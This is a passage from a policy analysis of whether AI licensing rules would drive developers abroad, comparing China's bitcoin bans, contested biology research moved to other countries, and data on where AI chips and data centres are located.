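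The best-known figures exaggerate the effect of China's September 2017 ban. Fulco (2018), in *Blocking Bitcoin*, reports that China's share of the world's cryptocurrency trading fell from 90% before the ban to 1% afterwards, and that the yen's share of bitcoin trading had passed 56% by mid-January 2018. But Rhodium Group's *Decoding Cryptocurrency in China* shows that the three big Chinese exchanges had already fallen from 98% of world trading to below 20% in February 2017, seven months before the ban. Trading had been free until then, so automated programs could buy and sell constantly. Much of that trading probably stopped, rather than moving elsewhere, once the exchanges charged fees and halted withdrawals.

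It is also unclear who did the extra trading in yen and won. If exchanges mostly serve people with local bank accounts, much of it was probably Japanese and Korean customers buying more, which would be substitution, not relocation. Japan had legalised bitcoin as a means of payment in April 2017, so its market might have grown anyway. Borri and Shaknov found that bitcoin became relatively more expensive in won, yen and dollars, which suggests extra demand in those markets, but South Korea's prices had already been unusually high months earlier.

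The two sets of findings are compatible. An identity check or a new registration rule takes a trader a few minutes, so opening a foreign bank account to avoid it is rarely worthwhile. When a government closes the exchange, the trader has to trade abroad, deal privately or stop trading. Feinstein and Werbach make an exception for "hard bans", which they accept can affect trading in a country.

An AI licence could be an ordinary rule for a developer that gets approval in a few weeks and a ban on the model for one that the government refuses. The many null results for ordinary rules provide very little evidence about what a refused developer would do.

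### Where the miners went

Mining is the closest of the three to AI, because miners own large numbers of specialised chips. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, uses location data from mining pools to estimate where miners are. (A pool is a group of miners who combine their guesses and share the winnings.) It measures each country's share of the network's hash rate, which is the number of guesses the network's machines make per second.

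| Share of world hash rate | June 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 34.3% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 21.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.8% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share of mining had been falling well before the ban, from 75% in September 2019 to just over 50% in January 2021, according to fDi Intelligence. Michel Rauchs of the Cambridge centre told the magazine that miners had seen political and regulatory risks growing for about a year and a half. One of them, Bit Digital, began moving its machines to the United States in March 2020. A comparison that starts on the day of the ban therefore leaves out the miners who had already left because they expected it.

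The reported fall to zero overstated the decline in Chinese mining. China reappeared in the data in September 2021 with 22% of the world's hash rate. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have built so much hidden capacity in one month. More probably, many had kept mining and hidden their location with virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country, and some then grew confident enough to use Chinese connections again. This could also have inflated other countries' shares in July and August. Germany had 3% of reported mining even though the centre knew of no significant mining there.

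The centre's figures imply that miners in China had a capacity of about 40 exahashes (40 billion billion guesses) per second in January 2022, compared with at least 75 a year earlier. Roughly half of the capacity seems to have survived the ban or come back, at small, scattered sites often using off-grid electricity. In the February 2026 notice, the government still tells officials to find and close existing mines, so it evidently thinks some remain.

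### Moving two million machines

The whole network's hash rate hit a low on June 27, 2021, had almost returned to its earlier level by December 21, and set a record in February 2022. Some of this recovery came from miners outside China adding new machines. But a Financial Times investigation, which fDi Intelligence cites, found that 14 of the largest mining companies had moved more than two million machines out of China by November, to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia.

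Mining machines are fairly easy to move. An Antminer S19, a popular model in 2021, weighs about 14 kilograms and draws 3.25 kilowatts. A miner can unplug it, ship it by air or sea, and plug it in at the new site. Owners had good reason to move quickly that year because bitcoin was at record prices, which made every idle week expensive.

Finding somewhere to plug the machines in was probably the slower part. Many of the two million machines were older models that used less power than an S19, but at 2 kilowatts each, all two million would still have needed 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. The United States had an advantage because its mining industry was already growing before the Chinese crackdown. Miners went to states with cheap electricity and available space, such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Bit Digital set up at a former industrial site near Buffalo that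 draws power from the Niagara River.

Kazakhstan was less prepared. Its hash rate peaked at 27 exahashes per second in October 2021. Then repeated power cuts, followed by a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022, forced miners to suspend operations. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners.

The ban may also be a real case of carbon leakage above 100%, in which emissions rise abroad by more than they fall at home. The Cambridge centre cites research by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

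### Mining machines and AI chips

Two million mining machines left China in five months. The table compares mining in 2021 with the training of a frontier AI model, to help assess whether an AI developer's chips could leave the United States as fast.

| | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI training | Harder to move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of equipment | Several thousand dollars a machine | About $3 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips | Not to ship, but idle time costs more |
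| Power per site | A few megawatts can be enough | Hundreds of megawatts, sometimes over a gigawatt | Yes |
| Cooling | Mostly fans | Mostly liquid, for the newest racks | Somewhat |
| Networking | An ordinary internet connection | Very fast links among thousands of chips | Yes |
| Suppliers | A few makers, mostly Chinese | Nvidia above all | Only if a government blocks sales |
| Spare power in the host country | Can be scattered in small amounts | Needed in one or a few places | Yes |

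Networking is probably the most important difference between mining and training AI models. Each mining machine makes its own guesses and needs very little data from the others, so a miner with 10,000 machines can spread them across twenty sheds. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly exchange results. If half of them are stuck at a port, the other half cannot simply do half of the planned run on schedule. Developers can split training between several sites, but each site must still be large and the links between them very fast.

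This makes spare power a much tighter limit for AI. Kazakhstan's peak shows how tight. The power that miners need is their hash rate multiplied by the energy each guess takes. At 50 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for the machines of 2021, the country's miners would have used

$$27.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{trillion guesses per second} \times 50\ \text{joules} \approx 1.4\ \text{gigawatts}$$

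One of today's largest AI campuses alone needs about that much power. Kazakhstan ran short of electricity even though its miners could spread out and switch off when the grid was under strain. A country hosting frontier training would need similar power in one place, with the cooling and network already built. Building all this from nothing would take much longer than shipping the hardware.

Shipping AI chips abroad costs little relative to their value. At $3 million, a rack of 72 chips weighing about 1.4 tonnes is worth more than $2,000 a kilogram, while air freight costs only a few dollars a kilogram. But the chips' high price makes delay expensive. A developer with $5 billion of chips that will be obsolete in five years would waste about $500 million by leaving them switched off for six months, before counting any delay to its next model. Mining companies also lost money while their machines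 were in transit, but a cluster that needs a specially built site would be out of use for longer.

Expensive chips also give AI developers a wider choice of host countries than miners have. Rauchs says that miners will always look for the cheapest electricity, since it is one of their main costs. An AI rack that draws 120 kilowatts uses about $74,000 of electricity a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, while its chips lose perhaps $600,000 in value. A developer could pay twice as much for power with little effect on its total costs, so it could consider countries where electricity is too expensive for miners.

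Miners moved abroad even though they depended on a few manufacturers, mainly Chinese, for their machines. China banned mining and trading, but owners could take their machines with them. An American AI developer would be in a weaker position if the government that imposed the licence also restricted chip exports. Whether it could do so depends on how far US law applies to companies abroad.

An AI developer could rent a foreign data centre for a single training run, but renting was of little use to a miner. A miner makes money by running its own machines, so renting someone else's in Texas would have left its machines in Sichuan idle. The developer could still use its American chips to serve customers or train smaller models. It could move its data and code abroad in days, so how soon the run could start would depend on how many suitable chips were already there and available to rent.

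## Whether contested biology moves to laxer countries

An AI developer could avoid a licence by renting a data centre abroad for a single training run. A Harvard biology team did something similar in 1978, when it borrowed a laboratory in England for a month to do an experiment that American rules made very difficult. Critics have since accused German chemical companies, crop scientists, virologists and fertility doctors of taking risky work to countries with lax rules. Regulation was often only part of the reason for moving, and some of the host countries did not have lax rules.

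### Gene splicing and the race to make insulin

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have spliced together, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Biologists worried early on that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 some leading researchers called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and in 1976 the NIH issued guidelines. These graded laboratories from P-1, close to an ordinary bench, to P-4, a sealed facility for the most dangerous germs, and specified which experiments needed which grade. They bound only scientists at institutions that took NIH money, though many companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines helped prevent a stricter law, according to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter of a 1984 report to Congress.

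Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted bacteria to make human insulin, which would give diabetics a cheap and almost unlimited supply. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) reported that the group had already made a form of rat insulin in a P-3 laboratory borrowed from MIT, because Harvard's own did not open until October 31, 1978. Work with human genes faced tighter rules. In the summer of 1978, Gilbert took students and postdoctoral researchers to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment.

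Accounts differ on why Walter Gilbert's team went to Britain for the experiment. Harvard's student newspaper said it was possible only there "because of less stringent regulations" (Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*). Gilbert said in an interview that the team went to Porton Down because it could get access to a P-4 laboratory there (DNA Learning Center, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*). The scientists flew over with their materials and a portable laboratory, changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready in case of an alarm.

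Gilbert clearly had to travel because of American rules, but the laboratory he went to was more secure than any at Harvard. British rules were not obviously looser either. From August 1978, British law required every laboratory, including commercial ones, to notify the authorities of such work, whereas the American guidelines did not legally bind private companies. Moving the experiment therefore did little to increase the risk of a microbe escaping.

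The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the team's human material, and the scientists ended up with the code for rat insulin again. That August, the Californian company Genentech was the first to produce human insulin, and it did so without leaving the country. Its scientists built the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells, and the rules restricted that method less, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and kept revising them every few months, which left American scientists with little reason to follow Gilbert abroad.

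### German chemical companies in the United States

In the late 1980s, the United States attracted new laboratories from German companies. The chemical company BASF decided in 1988 to build a biotechnology laboratory in Worcester, Massachusetts. Bayer announced laboratories in Connecticut and California, and Henkel chose Santa Rosa, California. Bain called this an exodus in *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence* and said that BASF was escaping environmentalists and regulators while looking for new markets.

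The companies did have a grievance. Hoechst's nearly finished $38 million biotechnology plant in Frankfurt, built to make human insulin, had sat idle since 1987 while politicians and scientists argued over the rules. It did not start production until 1998.

The Gene Technology Act of 1990 does not explain BASF's move, because BASF had chosen the United States two years earlier. In 1988 companies faced protest, and no one could say what a permit required. The legal uncertainty grew in November 1989, when a court in Hesse ruled that authorities could not approve Hoechst's plant until parliament passed a law on genetic engineering. The 1990 act was strict, but it gave companies a law under which they could apply for permits. AICGS (2011), an American institute that studies Germany, nevertheless blames the act for relocation. It says that after the act several chemical manufacturers transferred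 biotechnology research abroad and thousands of entrepreneurs left.

German companies had also wanted access to American scientists since before the dispute over rules began. In 1981 Hoechst agreed to give Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital, roughly $70 million for a department of molecular biology in return for first rights to its discoveries. Bayer had owned a company in Berkeley since the 1970s. Both companies would probably have done some of their research in the United States regardless of German law.

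BASF's laboratory was new investment, so it counts as diversion. It took longer and cost more than Gilbert's trip. BASF started construction in November 1990, more than two years after its decision, and expected to spend $84 million on a building for about 230 employees, 150 to 160 of them in research and development, as Leff reported for the newsletter BioWorld. The Worcester scientists later helped develop adalimumab, an arthritis drug sold as Humira that became one of the best-selling medicines in history.

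In Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech* (2011), Klaus Weber and colleagues argue that the anti-biotechnology movement hindered companies that had been among the first to see the commercial potential of genetic engineering. By the early 1990s, competitors that had started later had overtaken them. Germany loosened the act in 1993 and later subsidised new biotechnology companies, many of which did well for a while, but neither step brought the Worcester laboratory back.

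### Genetically modified crops

Growing a genetically modified (GM) crop in the European Union requires EU approval, and member governments have often voted against granting it. BASF waited about thirteen years for permission to grow Amflora, a GM potato that makes starch for industry, and received it in 2010. Research was legal throughout, though field trials needed permits and protesters sometimes destroyed the plants.

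In January 2012 BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology subsidiary, BASF Plant Science, from Limburgerhof in Germany to Raleigh, North Carolina, blaming a "lack of acceptance" of GM crops in many parts of Europe. According to eFeedLink (2012), BASF would reduce its Limburgerhof staff from 157 to 11 and close sites in Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden, which together had 63 jobs. The three sites would lose 209 posts, but BASF was cutting only 140 jobs in the region, so it probably moved about 70 to other sites.

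Not all of those went to America. BASF's press release, reposted by the campaign group GMWatch (2012), said the company would also strengthen its research in Ghent and Berlin. BASF Plant Science had already been in the Raleigh area since 1998, according to BASF's (2012) announcement of a $33 million expansion there, which included a greenhouse and laboratories. BASF moved the division's headquarters and some research to the United States and invested a good deal more there, but it kept a large research operation in Europe.

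BASF had threatened a similar move in 2004, when it said it would take research on GM plants abroad if German law continued to restrict the work, according to the GMWatch news story *BASF tries to bully German government* (2004). Anyone who dismissed the threat as lobbying would have seemed right until 2012. Companies may take years to act on a grievance, which is a reason to be careful in judging SB 53 and other recent laws.

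ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) quotes Peter Eckes, the president of BASF Plant Science, as saying that neither the political climate nor the regulations suggested that anyone could sell GM plants successfully in Europe in the years ahead. The main cause was therefore regulation and the public hostility behind it, but the rules that mattered were those on growing and selling crops. BASF could not win back European farmers by leaving, because the rules applied to its seeds wherever it developed them, but it could put its scientists near farmers in North and South America who were allowed to buy the seeds. A year later, BASF also gave up on European approval for its other potatoes (BASF 2013).

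A 2003 review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that applications for GM field trials in the EU had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998, when governments began blocking new approvals. Around 60% of the private companies in its survey had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. The survey did not establish how many of those projects continued elsewhere. Field trials have to take place in the soil and climate where farmers will grow the crop, so many trials of European varieties probably stopped rather than moved abroad.

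European rules are now moving closer to those of the countries that gained the research. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the strict GM law also covers gene-edited plants, in which scientists change a plant's own DNA, often without adding any from another species. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament approved a regulation that partly reverses this ruling (*Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). It treats gene-edited plants much like ordinary crops if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Other gene-edited plants (NGT-2) stay under stricter rules, and member states may ban their cultivation.

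According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, the regulation covers imports and applies two years after it enters into force, so it will not apply before the summer of 2028. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) compares the approach to rules in the United States, Brazil and parts of Asia, and reports that campaign groups call it deregulation by the back door. The regulation changes little for older GM crops that carry genes from other species, which were BASF's main business in 2012.

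### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses in ways that might make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. People often call this gain-of-function research, though the term also covers much harmless biology. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. This affected 21 NIH projects, but the agency later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review risky proposals case by case.

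Like the stem-cell limits, the pause applied only to federal money. But it also covered federal money spent abroad, so an American virologist could not have avoided it by using an NIH grant at a foreign laboratory.

Some critics say that American taxpayers paid for restricted research to continue in China, in a less careful laboratory, even though the United States would have thought the experiments too dangerous at home. From 2014 to 2019 the NIH funded a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Some of the work involved altered viruses. Shi Zhengli, who led the research in Wuhan, told the journal Science in 2020 that her group did some of its coronavirus work at the second of four biosafety levels. American collaborators at the University of North Carolina used the stricter third level for similar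 work.

NIH officials and EcoHealth replied that the study fell outside the pause, which covered only experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous in mammals. In 2016 the NIH had asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied to its work, and accepted its answer on condition that the work stop at once if an altered virus grew much better than expected. The timing also weakens the critics' case, because the grant began in mid-2014, a few months before the pause. EcoHealth also had an obvious scientific reason to work in China, where the bats live.

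Later findings supported the critics on oversight. The NIH told Congress in October 2021 that an altered virus had made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2023 the health department's inspector general concluded that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The NIH said the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, but this does not cover any work the Wuhan laboratory did with other money.

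The United States funded experiments on altered coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause and supervised them poorly. Whether this was "restricted" research depends on the definition. Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told a congressional committee in 2024 that the agency had funded gain-of-function research there in the generic sense of the term, but not in the sense covered by the rules. There is no good evidence that the pause moved the work abroad. None of the 21 paused projects is known to have gone to Wuhan, and no one seems to have compared American and foreign output in the field before and after 2014, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells.

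President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, on the safety of biological research, reflects much of the critics' account. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused such funding inside the United States until officials wrote a new policy. The order can't stop foreign governments from funding the research themselves.

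### A birth arranged through Mexico

Some women carry harmful mutations in their mitochondria, small structures that supply cells with energy and have their own DNA. In mitochondrial replacement, a doctor moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people.

American law effectively bans the technique without forbidding it outright. The FDA claims authority over it, so a clinic needs the agency's permission, but since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application that involves a heritable genetic change to an embryo.

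John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, treated his patient shortly before Congress acted. At the time, a clinic already needed the FDA's permission but could still apply for it. The patient had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease (刘, 2026, *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*). Zhang's team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to her at a clinic in Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules" (Center for Genetics and Society, *This Rogue Doctor Wants to Charge Women $100,000*). The baby was born in April 2016. Only the transfer had to move abroad, and Zhang's remark suggests that the main reason was to avoid needing the FDA's permission.

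Zhang may have been wrong about Mexican law. The legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued in 2017 that Mexico's federal regulations did apply and allowed research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility, which was not this patient's problem. If they are right, the advantage of working in Mexico was weak enforcement rather than an absence of law.

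The FDA still had authority over Zhang because he worked in New York. When he began marketing the technique to older women through a company called Darwin Life, the agency wrote to him in August 2017. It told him that exporting such embryos also broke its rules, and he took down the website and promised to comply, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*.

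BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* describes an investigation by *Nature* that found other clinics, in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine, advertising mitochondrial replacement to women with no mitochondrial disease for more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. This is mostly substitution, since foreign clinics are selling a treatment that American clinics are not allowed to offer.

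There is little evidence that mitochondrial replacement works for women with infertility. 刘 cites a study of 30 participants that produced one birth. In another study, three of the 19 women aged 36 to 39 gave birth. Neither study had a control group. In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, Macintosh (2026) is more hopeful about the research and argues that the American restrictions harm patients who could have had healthy children. Doctors worry that clinics are not following up the children, in whom side effects might not appear until adulthood.

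It is hard to say how many patients travel because of the law. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine lists access, cost and privacy as motives alongside regulation, and notes that nobody has a precise count of people who go abroad for fertility treatment.

### Embryo-editing companies

The same American restriction covers editing the genes of embryos that will become babies. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had been looking for places that allow embryo editing (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025, *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*). Its investors include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Long, one of the reporters, told KQED that the United Arab Emirates was one possibility. According to Business Standard (2025), Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would not begin human trials until it had established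 that editing was safe.

Two competitors, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have already closed. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that Bootstrap ran out of money and that Manhattan broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, had expected his first customers to be couples travelling to countries with loose IVF rules. Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, started Origin Genomics in March 2026. The new company says that it will operate only in the United States and do only research for now. It hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if American law changes.

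These companies have talked about moving more often than they have done it. Neither of the two that closed had announced a scientific breakthrough, and no one has reported a birth resulting from any of the companies' work. Moving to a permissive country would not give them a reliable technique or willing investors. Will Harborne, of the investment firm LongGame Ventures, told the Financial Times that ethical concerns made his firm reluctant to invest in embryo editing in the near future. Manhattan's other founder, Eriona Hysolli, thought regulatory uncertainty might also be putting investors off.

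### What the cases have in common

| Case | People involved | Equipment | Need for the home market | Rule at home | Was the host laxer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard insulin team | A professor and a few juniors | A P-4 laboratory, borrowed | None | Strict containment | Not in practice |
| BASF in Worcester | About 230 | An $84 million building | Weak, as America was a large market too | Unclear, and plants could stand idle | Yes, mainly because its rules were settled |
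| BASF Plant Science | About 210 posts cut or moved | Greenhouses and laboratories, partly in place | Already lost | Research legal, sale nearly impossible | Yes, for growing and selling crops |
| Coronavirus research | Small academic groups | Secure laboratories and local bats | None | Funding pause, with exemptions | Yes, but no proven move |
| Mitochondrial replacement | One doctor's team | A fertility clinic | Patients can travel | FDA permission required, then an effective ban from December 2015 | Yes, at least in enforcement |
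| Embryo editing | Start-ups | A laboratory and a fertility clinic | Patients can travel | Effective ban | Companies are still looking |

Small teams moved fastest. Gilbert spent a month at Porton Down and Zhang needed only one clinic, whereas BASF took more than two years to start building in Worcester. Regulation was also most clearly the cause when a small team faced rules that made its work very difficult at home. Because small teams and severe rules appeared together in those cases, it is hard to tell which mattered more. Six cases are too few to settle the question, and people remember all six because something moved or seemed to move.

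A fertility clinic depends less on its home market than a drug company does, because patients can travel to it. An American couple can fly to Kyiv for treatment and come home, and the FDA cannot intervene. The agency could stop Zhang only because he kept a business in New York. People could use a foreign AI model without traveling.

An AI developer could send a team as small as Gilbert's to supervise one training run abroad, but like him, it would have difficulty finding a host with the right facility to lend. This tends to limit how lax the host can be, because countries with excellent laboratories usually have regulators, often strict ones. Britain permits mitochondrial replacement, but only to avoid serious disease, and doctors are closely following the eight or more children born there. A patient treated under those rules adds much less risk than one treated by a clinic that never sees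 the child again, even though both are treated in countries that count as "permissive". People who needed only a fertility clinic had a much wider choice of hosts, including badly supervised ones.

### Whether professional norms held people back

Biologists have sometimes agreed not to do an experiment anywhere, which removes the reason to move abroad. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA began as an appeal from scientists, and colleagues in other countries generally respected it. In January 2012, about forty influenza researchers from several countries voluntarily stopped a type of bird-flu research. They planned to stop for 60 days but held off for a year. Both agreements worked partly because the fields were small and a scientist who broke the agreement would have had trouble publishing.

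Norms did not stop He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, although China had seemed permissive about such work. His punishment probably did more than the condemnation to deter others from trying the same thing there. In 2025 three gene- and cell-therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing, but Preventive and its competitors depend more on investors and paying customers than on other geneticists' approval.

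Like those companies, frontier AI developers need the respect of other researchers to recruit, but they don't need a journal to accept their work before they can sell it. An informal agreement among AI researchers not to train certain models abroad would have to outweigh the money to be made by doing so, and the mitochondrial clinics suggest that a few companies would ignore it.

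## How firmly chips, money and researchers hold frontier AI in place

Walter Gilbert could take his insulin experiment to Porton Down because Britain already had a suitable laboratory. An American AI developer that wanted to train a model without a licence would need a host country with a huge number of AI chips already running, or the time to build a data centre and fill it. It would also need investors who tolerated the move and staff who would go along with it. Chips are probably the strongest constraint at present, but they limit where a developer can move its existing operations much more than where it can invest next.

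### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. (GPUs are the chips most developers use for AI, and a cluster is a large group of them wired together.) Germany, Japan and France had very little, although they have long had powerful scientific supercomputers.

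Epoch has since tried a different method, based on customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so the records show roughly where they go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which links to a database of chip imports updated in November 2026, puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72%. China's share is about 10%, including chips it makes itself. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026), so the concentration seems to be increasing.

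*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts the European Union's share below 5%. According to the report, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. The report's figure for the United States is also about three-quarters, but it is for May 2025, like Epoch's older estimate, so it is probably that same estimate and not independent confirmation.

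These estimates count different things, and each has gaps:

| Epoch dataset | What it counts | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Performance of known large clusters, by country | US about 75%, China 15% (May 2025) | Unreported systems, above all in China |
| Chip imports | Compute delivered since 2022, by country | US 72%, China about 10% | Smuggling, and chips not yet installed |
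| Chip ownership | Compute, by owner | Five American companies own 71% (end of 2025) | Where the chips are and who rents them |
| Data centre sites | Sites visible in satellite images and permits | 86 sites with about 44% of world compute | Everything at other sites |

Smuggling is the best-documented gap in chip export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Customs records suggest that some chips came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

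If the import data missed every smuggled chip, China's true share would be closer to 15% than 10%. The American share would barely change, because most of those chips would already be counted under some other country. None of these datasets shows who is using the chips, which is a more serious gap for an American licence.

### Why a working cluster stays where it is

A frontier training cluster needs a lot of power in one place, liquid cooling and very fast links, all of which are harder to move than its chips. The chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the cost of building a data centre, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, so that share of its value could in principle be moved by air.

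The remaining fifth takes the time. Large transformers, which connect a site to high-voltage lines, are custom-made, and buyers in North America wait more than two years for them on average. Developers can generate power on site with gas turbines instead, but the big ones also take two to three years or more to arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from project approval to running chips:

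| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These rough medians leave out the early search for land and permits, and the Emirati figure does not account for the war with Iran.

A new 100-megawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that rate, the owner of a one-gigawatt cluster who packed it up and waited a year for a building abroad would give up more than $20 billion. A sensible owner would build the foreign site first. By the time it was ready, the old chips would be two years older, so it would make more sense to fill the new building with new ones. Existing clusters therefore stay where they are even when the industry as a whole is moving abroad.

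Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so they could not take them abroad anyway. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also develop models, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity. Under the plan Epoch AI recorded in 2025 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle would lease the cluster, Microsoft would lease it from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent it from Microsoft. Each company has its own contracts and reasons to keep the machines in Texas. A developer that left might also have to keep paying rent for chips it no longer used.

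Renting also makes leaving easier, though, because a developer that wanted chips abroad could ask its existing cloud provider for them. American cloud companies have data centres all over the world and about 70% of the European cloud market, according to The Recursive, a publication about European technology.

### Using chips from a distance

Developers rarely work near the chips they use. An engineer in San Francisco can start a training run in Indiana over the internet, and could start one in Abu Dhabi the same way. Once the code and training data are at the data center, nearly all the heavy traffic is between chips in the same cluster, so the distance to San Francisco hardly matters.

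Chinese developers have shown that this works on a commercial scale. They could not legally buy the best American chips, so they rented them in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia until a US rule of November 2026 put the arrangement in doubt, according to seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026). Their headquarters and most of their engineers did not have to leave China.

An American developer in the same position would have to find enough chips to rent. If the United States has 72% of recent compute and China 10%, the rest of the world shares 18%. Much of that is in sites too small for frontier training, and other customers are already using it. A rich developer might outbid those customers. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so there is a lot of lower-value work to displace. But the developer would need to displace it at one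 site, or at a few sites with fast links between them, and Europe doesn't seem to have a site large enough.

How easily a company could avoid the licensing law by moving abroad therefore depends on the law's threshold. Few foreign sites could host the very largest training runs. But if the law also covers models well behind the frontier, a company could probably rent enough computing power to train those in any of several countries.

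### How fast new building could shift the balance

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that most of its computing capacity is less than a year old. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI, the compute chipmakers sell each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *AI chips* covers.

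Let $s$ be the American share of installed compute, $n$ the American share of new compute, and $g$ the factor by which the total grows in a year. If few chips retire, the American share a year later is

$$s_{\text{next}} = \frac{s}{g} + n\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

Suppose that $s$ is 75% and that $n$ suddenly drops to 50%, which would be diversion on a very large scale. With $g$ at 2.6, the American share falls to 60% after one year and 54% after two. With $g$ at 3.3, it falls to 58% and then 52%. These declines happen even if no existing chips are unplugged.

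No large move of compute abroad is happening now, since the American share of new compute has been rising. Such a move also couldn't happen quickly. The largest sites take nearly two years to build, so companies have already chosen most of the places where chips will go in 2027 and much of 2028. Chips usually arrive last, so an owner could redirect an order to a foreign building that was ready early, but few buildings with that much power are empty.

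After those two years, the choice of country could be quite sensitive to policy. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. The Emirates came first and the United States second, only 3.5% apart in value over the life of the site. A year's delay cost the American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, and dropped the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Doubling the price of electricity cost less.

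A training licence requirement would not leave an American data centre idle, because its chips could still serve customers or train models below the threshold. The owner would lose much less than a year's revenue, unless the site was built mainly for training. A 100-megawatt site is also now too small for frontier training, so the ranking may not apply to the larger sites that such training needs. Still, the margins are narrow enough that slow, unpredictable licensing might push some new training sites abroad, even if no existing site moved.

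### What the Gulf and Europe plan to build

Several countries want to host those sites. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's cluster database. They are plans from 2025, and Epoch marks some as guesses.

| Project | Planned power | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt | About 2029 |
| The wider UAE–US campus around it | 5 gigawatts | 2030 |
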